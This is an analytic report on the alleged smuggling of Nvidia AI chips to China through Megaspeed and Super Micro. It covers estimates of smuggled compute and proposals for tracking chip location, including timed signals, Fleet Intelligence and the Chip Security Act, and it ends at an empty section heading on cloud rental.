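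Before the scandal of November 2026, Nvidia already had a national security team and a trade compliance team, as The Indian Express reports, and it kept a "no sell" list of companies it refused to supply. It also inspected some large installations. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia says its due diligence has led to prosecutions. It also refuses to service diverted systems, which a spokesperson told Gerut makes diversion "a recipe for failure". The prices Chinese buyers pay suggest that many are willing to do without the service.

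### Megaspeed

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. It soon became one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Its best-known executive was Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. US authorities suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion China calls groundless.

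The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. American officials worried that Megaspeed could send the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. If that account is right, Nvidia had a warning from the US government about nine months before it stopped selling to Megaspeed.

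In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Commerce and Justice departments gave these dates in a statement on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes.

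*The New York Times* made the investigation public in October 2025, and Nvidia answered that its own visits had found no diversion. Jensen Huang's later testimony makes that answer look incomplete, because he said the reason for the June ban was that Megaspeed was reluctant to show Nvidia every box. Nvidia may well have found no diversion, but it couldn't rule diversion out without seeing every box. When Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the earlier denials at the hearing, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

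Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage, in someone else's data centre or in China.

Later press estimates are higher and harder to interpret. The Information reported in November 2026 that at least 240,000 chips worth about $7.5 billion had allegedly gone to China through companies linked to Alice Huang. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia* breaks this down into $4.6 billion through Megaspeed, $2 billion through a Malaysian company called Speedmatrix, and the rest through a Shanghai cloud company. The Megaspeed figure seems to count everything the company imported as diverted, which is hard to reconcile with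 the 86,000 GPUs Nvidia says it saw.

The highest figure, about $12 billion for March 2024 to June 2025, comes from *The Wall Street Journal*. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* reports it as the value of the chips Megaspeed allegedly sent to China. Senators Wyden and Warren gave nearly the same figure for the same months, but as the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. The difference matters because some or even most of the chips it bought may have stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese customers could lawfully rent them.

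Megaspeed's ownership could change that conclusion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered there, the headquarters test made it illegal to sell Megaspeed advanced chips without a licence. A vendor can investigate a customer's owners before shipping, and Megaspeed was an obvious candidate for investigation because it was spun off from a Chinese firm.

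The US government added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed had said the week before that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. Neither the company nor its executives had been charged. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Shareholder Suit as Congress Schedules Huang Interview* (2026) points out that the joint statement of 17 November did not establish that chips went to China.

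The listing came 17 months after Nvidia's own ban, which other sellers didn't have to follow. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says Megaspeed kept buying chips in the meantime. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that he has also asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's affiliates. Bloomberg's import figures ran until November 2025, which would fit his account, though late deliveries of earlier orders could also explain them.

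McGuire thinks even the listing is too narrow, because BIS left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing already covers the best Nvidia and AMD chips, so the omission mainly affects weaker ones.

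Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that it had traced Blackwell systems to data centres in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang. Two Chinese companies had listed the machines in financing documents, one of them as collateral for a $14 million loan. Reporters entered one machine's serial number in a public warranty database and found that it came from the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which says it follows the law. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent the machines there, and it wasn't clear whether the machines had US licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). But journalists were able to trace a server to its maker from a loan filing, so Nvidia and its partners can presumably do the same for any serial number that turns up in China.

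Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. He said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. Lawmakers who had questioned both men in private said Huang described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. It is therefore unclear which senior Nvidia executive was supposed to act on a warning about a customer.

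### Super Micro

The largest smuggling case to reach a court concerns the server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment unsealed in March 2026 against three people associated with the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, according to its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

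Prosecutors say the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. They say Company-1 presented itself as the user, then had many of the servers repacked and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

When Super Micro's compliance staff came to inspect the servers, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas, and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. If the allegations are true, even the company that sold the servers and had the right to ask where they were could not rely on its own audit.

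Nvidia was further away still. Its sale to Super Micro was a sale to an American company, which needed no export licence, and the false information about the user came from inside its customer. Washington was also pressing Nvidia at the time about someone else. In the same month that investigators asked for its Megaspeed records, hundreds of millions of dollars of servers were allegedly on their way to China through Company-1. (Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies.)

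Nvidia had only crude ways to put pressure on Super Micro. It could have stopped supplying one of its major server makers, which would have hurt many lawful buyers, or demanded a list of end users, which the conspirators would have falsified. BIS had a better tool because it could hold shipments to a particular buyer. According to Epoch AI, it put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

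One simple check might have worked for either company. The indictment alleges that Company-1 didn't have the capacity to store or use all the servers it ordered. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. Even at the 10.2 kilowatts that Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers draw, these would have needed:

80,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 102 megawatts

The newer servers need more power. A buyer can fill a warehouse with replica servers, but faking a data centre with a 100-megawatt power supply is much harder. A seller that compared each large customer's orders with its electricity contracts would have had good reason to ask questions. The check would miss small buyers like the Florida company, and a dishonest customer with one real data centre could still order more servers than it needed.

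The government can punish companies that break export rules themselves. In February 2026 BIS announced the maximum penalty, $252 million, against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The threat of such a fine gives Super Micro's owners a strong reason to watch their executives, but Nvidia has much less reason to watch those executives unless the government can show that it knew about their violations.

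### How many chips

Nobody has counted all the smuggled chips, and the totals that researchers can document are small. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so the true total is almost certainly far higher, and researchers have to model the undocumented chips to estimate it.

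CNAS published the first well-known estimate in June 2025. It simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers and place large orders. CNAS based the size and number of orders on press reports, and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

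A search of three Chinese online marketplaces, done as a check, found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock totaled about 100,000 H100s. Sellers may exaggerate or advertise the same chips twice, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, which covers a longer period, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 159,000 of these arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when smugglers had more of the powerful Blackwell chips. The researchers estimated the total in two ways.

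They first listed the known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Then they adjusted for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect about 25% of smuggling. If half of the alleged compute reached China, the total is 282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 564,000. Epoch AI also considers detection rates of 10% and 80% possible, which would give totals of 1.4 million and 176,000. The detection rate is the most important number in the calculation, and Epoch AI based its central guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

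Two unproved cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged. The full model allows for this uncertainty by assuming that between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China. If a court cleared the Super Micro defendants and somebody found Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, this half of the estimate would be much smaller.

The researchers' second approach was to multiply the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, based on reporters' conversations with the sellers. They assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, compared with 530,000 from the first approach. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures rely on some of the same press reports. The second approach also borrows from the CNAS model, as does a third public estimate, 452,000,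 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, so the three estimates shouldn't be treated as independent.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that trade data were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

If the central estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. Export controls could then have kept China well behind the United States in total computing power while still letting one or two Chinese developers assemble enough chips for a leading model. Smuggling on this scale undermines the aim of denial much more than a count of blocked sales would suggest. It also weakens oversight, because 660,000 H100-equivalents is 33 times the size of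 Sastry and colleagues' example cluster, and no American regulator knows where most of that computing power is.

### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026 a small research group called Unemployment Labs reported finding signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the weights of six Chinese AI models released since April. Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. The models' developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, had made the weights public.

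The method relies on the random numbers a developer fills a model with before training. A formula generates them from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original pattern.

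The researchers searched for the seed and the number of cores that would reproduce those traces. Two of the six models matched the chips with 148 cores, and four matched those with 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* reports that the match disappeared when they tried a different number of cores. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that they also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it gave the right answer each time. The only alternative explanation they could think of was specially configured AMD hardware, which they ruled out for one model and thought very unlikely for the other five.

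This is good evidence that Chinese developers had access to Blackwell chips. Strictly, it shows only which chips generated the starting numbers, though a developer would have little reason to start on one kind of chip and train on another. It can't show whether anyone smuggled the chips, because a B200 produces the same numbers in Shanghai as in Malaysia, and the weights don't record where the chip was or who owned it. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers acknowledge this limit. When these companies trained the models, renting Blackwell chips abroad was not illegal in itself.

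The size of the training runs doesn't show where the compute came from either. The group estimated, without much confidence, that some of the clusters cost $200–300 million at about $70,000 per chip. That is roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips, or at most about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is under 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute. Smugglers or a single large data centre in Malaysia could have supplied that much.

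A developer may also use both routes. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with GB300 chips and of gaining access to more in Thailand. Investigators would need rental contracts, network records or the machines' serial numbers to tell the two routes apart. Nvidia probably doesn't have the contracts or network records, but it has the serial numbers of everything it sold.

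### Whether Nvidia could have known

According to Reuters, Nvidia's supporters say that the company may never have had verified evidence of diversion and can't track every product after a sale. The Super Micro case supports them, as do the purchases through Lenovo and the small resellers in China, which Nvidia could hardly have policed on its own. CNAS adds a milder explanation for poor checks, that AI chip companies have much less experience than arms makers in exporting sensitive goods.

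Critics reply that Nvidia had warnings and played them down. Huang once said that a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and wouldn't fit in a pocket or a backpack, but smugglers were shipping servers as freight through intermediary companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client, and whether it was selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". After the House interviews, Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", according to KIOS. That phrase resembles a legal test in the export regulations, under which the authorities can infer knowledge if a company consciously disregards the facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more.

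The critics' case is strongest on Megaspeed. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI name Nvidia itself and a server maker called Aivres as Megaspeed's suppliers, so Nvidia dealt with the company directly. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, Huang knew one of its executives personally, and US officials reportedly passed on their suspicions in 2024. Nvidia also had a motive to wait, since Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars of chips and no one had shown that selling to it was illegal. In Kraakman's terms, Nvidia could easily have prevented further sales but lacked enough private incentive to do so.

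Still, no rule clearly required Nvidia to drop Megaspeed when it did. The government had the same suspicions, more power to investigate, and the ability to stop every American supplier from selling to Megaspeed. A vendor might reasonably have taken the government's inaction as a sign that the evidence was weak. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, so its decision is better evidence that pressure works than that Nvidia polices its customers unprompted.

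Most of the evidence that would settle the argument about Megaspeed is in Nvidia's files. The reports its inspectors wrote between September 2024 and June 2025 would show when they first noticed the unopened boxes and whom they told. If they told senior managers early and sales continued at the same pace, the critics are right. If Megaspeed let them see everything until the last visit, Nvidia's account is much more convincing. Shipping records would show whether chips kept reaching Megaspeed or its affiliates through server makers after June 2025, and whether Nvidia tried to stop those shipments.

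Nvidia's treatment of other customers matters as much. If it put many companies on its no-sell list before any official asked about them, it screened customers better than the Megaspeed case suggests. Some of those companies would need to be big buyers, because refusing a small one costs Nvidia almost nothing. In the Super Micro case, the question is whether anyone at Nvidia knew the name of Company-1 and compared that company's orders with its data centres.

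The authorities may already have some of these records. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, some of them months before the hearings, according to an anonymous source quoted by KIOS. The source says Nvidia is cooperating and investigators do not regard it as a target. Investigators could begin with the 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia didn't find at Megaspeed's sites, by comparing the serial numbers of the chips Nvidia shipped with those its inspectors saw.

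## Tracking chips after they are sold

A serial number helps investigators only after someone finds the chip in the wrong place. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Location verification, which means technical or physical checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, could let BIS or a vendor notice missing chips in time to stop the customer's next order.

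### Documents, inspections and returned chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare six kinds of check that they think could be working within about a year. The table gives their ratings, which are judgements rather than test results.

| Method | What a good result shows | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The paperwork agrees about who received the chips | Relatively established | Low |
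| On-site inspection | The chips that inspectors examined are in the building | Established | High |
| Fixed cameras | The chips on a live video feed are in the building | Relatively established | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Staff can find the chips an auditor asks to see | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return requests | The chosen chips were near enough to deliver in a day or two | New | High |
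| Timed signals | A working chip is within some distance of a known server | New | High |

An auditor checks documents by picking a sample of chips and following each one through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. The work is cheap, and AI models could do much of the reading. But smugglers can forge papers, and chips are hard to trace beyond the few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks are mostly good for confirming that American companies aren't selling directly to forbidden buyers.

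Attestations, in which an owner certifies that it still has its chips, depend even more on the owner's honesty. They may be good enough for a company like Microsoft, which has a lot to lose by lying, but a shell company could easily sign a false one.

Inspectors can check chips in person, but visits take a lot of staff time, and inspectors can still be fooled. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly displayed replica servers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and make sure the machines run. A working chip can also prove its identity cryptographically, which is much harder to fake than a sticker.

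Inspecting a site by video is cheaper than visiting it, but a dishonest operator could now replace the live picture with an AI-generated one. The auditor therefore asks for unpredictable actions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Neither method reveals anything about undeclared sites. International nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they relied heavily on routine inspections of known facilities.

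For a random return request, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already swap out faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year, so a few more removals would hardly disturb it. The method works because a small random sample can expose a large theft:

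chance of catching a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number requested)

If a company has diverted 5% of its chips and is asked to produce 10 chosen at random, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be missing. Asking for 60 raises the chance to 95%, even if the company owns 50,000. But BIS would first need a registry of which company holds which chip, and embassy staff would have to recognise a replica with the right serial number.

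BIS is short of money and its technology is old. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They propose that vendors or private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking, although no accreditation scheme exists yet.

### Timing a chip's reply

A cheaper way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that vendors could probably add this check to chips with software alone. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

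Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. In practice it would take longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

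Smugglers can make a chip look further away than it is by holding back its reply or sending it by a roundabout route, but to make it look nearer they would have to send the signal faster than light. An ordinary computer in Singapore couldn't answer for a chip in Shanghai, because it doesn't have the chip's key. It would have to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A chip that replies slowly could be in Shanghai, or in a Singapore data centre with a congested network. So the test works best if owners have to produce a quick reply and the authorities investigate owners who can't.

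The figure of 200 km applies to ordinary fibre, but radio links and a newer type of hollow fibre carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the minimum reply time for Shanghai to about 25 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private high-speed lines to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. A regulator could prevent this by basing the time limit on the speed of light instead of normal internet speeds. A Singapore landmark that accepted only replies within 12 milliseconds would rule out everywhere more than 1,800 km away, whatever line the smugglers used. That would exclude Shanghai and even the southern Chinese island of Hainan, while leaving honest operators in Singapore and southern Malaysia plenty of time to answer.

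The test is much less precise than GPS. Even a 2-millisecond reply can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. This is a problem if a licence ties the chips to one building, but matters little if a government only wants to keep them out of China. Ruling out China is harder for chips near its border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, and every millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 100 km to the possible distance.

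The test locates the key, not the chip. If smugglers could extract the key, they could leave it in a computer in Malaysia and take the chip to China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make the results much more trustworthy. Smugglers could also hack a landmark and falsify its measurements.

The equipment is cheap by Nvidia's standards. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that doubts the idea, cites estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmarks, or about $25,000 each. Vendors would also have to pay for audits, incident response and coordination between their legal, engineering and sales teams.

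A more serious difficulty is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Servers diverted on the way to a data centre would never be tested, and the test would have revealed nothing about the unopened boxes at Megaspeed. Honest owners' chips can also fail to respond. CSIS notes that some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. As a hypothetical example, if owners registered a million chips and 2% of the honestly held ones did not respond in a given week, inspectors would have about 20,000 chips to investigate in addition to any smuggled ones.

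*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, judges timed signals backed by physical inspections to be the best method available, but finds "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. The main benefits would be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, it might have to report its own customers.

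Some chip engineers suggest a check that doesn't use distance. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one describes systems that constantly check whether neighbouring systems are still there. This shows whether the machines have stayed together, but not where they are. A thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

### Fleet Intelligence

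Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors its chips inside data centres. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and has offered it free to all owners and operators of its data-centre chips since May 2026. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence mainly as a maintenance tool. It reports each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults, and whether its drivers and firmware (the chip's built-in software) are up to date. Operators can see their machines grouped by site.

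On Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the program also collects signed measurements from the chip itself. Every day, Nvidia uses these to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer this check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so its reports on those chips probably depend more on the honesty of whoever controls the server.

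The program only observes. If it detected a smuggled chip in China, Nvidia couldn't switch the chip off, according to Tom's Hardware, though it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there. But a smuggler has no reason to install the program.

That weakness is smaller for the foreign neoclouds that will have to use the tool. If a neocloud had bought 20,000 chips and only 12,000 were reporting, Nvidia could ask about the other 8,000. In its announcement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia presented the tool as a way for these neoclouds to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. It also said it would continue its own visits to customers' sites.

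Fleet Intelligence then covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. At $40,000 each, they would have cost $4 billion, or about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and didn't explain how it would determine a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also didn't disclose any penalty for companies that refuse. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a version of the timing test for Blackwell chips, which would make the location reports much harder to fake.

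The requirement also doesn't apply to American companies, or to foreign companies that say they want the chips for their own use. A front like the fake Florida property company could therefore still buy servers without installing anything.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon replace Nvidia's voluntary rule with a legal one. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act had cleared, with few changes, the last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill.

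A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to act. After that, any advanced AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether somebody had illegally diverted it. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site or timed signals would count, so the mechanism needn't be part of the chip. The Commerce Department would choose between the options.

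The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in a July 2025 draft, would let American companies that keep secure control of their chips simply certify that they still have them all. Anyone licensed or otherwise authorised to export the chips would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every chip's location and current user, much like the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe.

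This duty would make chip vendors whistleblowers in Kraakman's sense, and as whistleblowers usually are, they would be tempted to avoid learning what they would have to report. The Act would reduce that temptation if the required checks produced the information whether the vendor wanted it or not. Timed signals would produce it far more reliably than certifications.

The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version of the bill mentions only "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment in or out beforehand to hide violations, so Rehman wants visits to be random or at very short notice. She also thinks the bill's one-year maximum is too long; the version introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 allowed 180 days. The Commerce Department could solve both problems without a change to the bill,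 because it can take less than the full year and periodic inspections can be unannounced.

### The dispute over feasibility

Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress that the plan might not work. Its president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) that the group couldn't support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushed and costly security features could undermine global trust in American chips.

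However, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him that tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said Nvidia representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. He wants the bill to pass, but he is a former physicist who has designed chips. When he first proposed tracking, he told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

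Other evidence supports Foster on the narrow point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Researchers have made a simple version work on H100s. The association's complaint about on-chip mechanisms also applies more to the original bill than to the version the committee passed later in March, which would accept inspections instead.

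The association is right, however, that nobody has tested timed signals on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to cheat. The Action Fund calls this a "Catch-22", since the industry opposes deployment until someone has proved the technology on a global scale. One way out would be to start gradually, and CSET suggests that BIS first let each company choose its own method and require a single method only after a trial period.

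The timetable is also in doubt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated timed signals as highly feasible but expected them to take two to four years, which would mean mid-2027 at the earliest. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year points to autumn 2027. If the Act became law in December 2026, the one-year deadline would fall in December 2027, so vendors could probably meet it only if the work went well. The Commerce Department could use inspections until the signals were ready.

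Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the tracking bill, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof". He argued that smugglers' past success at hiding chips showed why the authorities needed new methods.

### Whether foreign buyers would trust tracked chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. A back door is a hidden way past a device's normal security. The regulator cited American experts who had reportedly said the chips could reveal their users' locations or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the allegation and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Taipei Times (2025). But within about a week Michael Kratsios of the White House confirmed that the US government was discussing changes to chips to make them easier to track.

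CSIS fears that the Chip Security Act would make such suspicions much more common. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device that would have let the US government read users' messages. Foreign companies advertised their products as safer, and American companies lost sales. CSIS adds that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because the United States controls its software. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that vendors may have good commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a legal requirement would look like government control.

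Supporters reply that a location check is far less intrusive than the Clipper chip. Timed signals need neither a back door nor a kill switch, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, and they reveal nothing about what a chip is computing. The chip could measure the distance itself and report only that it was in an allowed area. Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's reporting program. Six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that verification would bring faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

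The H20 affair is weak evidence that tracking itself reduces sales. China summoned Nvidia when no American law required tracking, and it also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Rejecting the Act wouldn't remove China's suspicion or its preference for domestic chips. Buyers in other countries couldn't easily avoid tracking by switching to AMD, because the Act would cover AMD too. They could turn to Huawei, or later to European or Israeli designers, but only if those companies had enough good chips to sell.

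Foreign buyers have some reason to worry that stricter controls will follow. Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The July 2025 draft says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, which doesn't forbid them. Clearly banning them would reassure buyers more, but it would rule out the mutual halt in Plan A.

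### Older chips and unknown users

Tracking would come too late for most of the chips already abroad, including those that smugglers have taken to China. Nvidia could offer the timing test to existing owners as a software update, but smugglers wouldn't install it, and other owners might install it and later remove it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that H100s seem to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, but it is probably not secure enough, so a reliable system may need new chips. The untracked chips will matter less as newer ones outperform them, provided smugglers can't get those too.

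Even perfect tracking wouldn't reveal who is using a chip. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. If a Beijing company rented an entire data centre in Malaysia, every chip there could respond to its landmark server within 2 milliseconds, and inspectors would find every serial number in the correct rack.

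## Renting computing power in other countries

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without buying or moving them. BIS controls the movement of goods, software and technology. For nearly twenty years it held that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

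### A legal way around the chip ban

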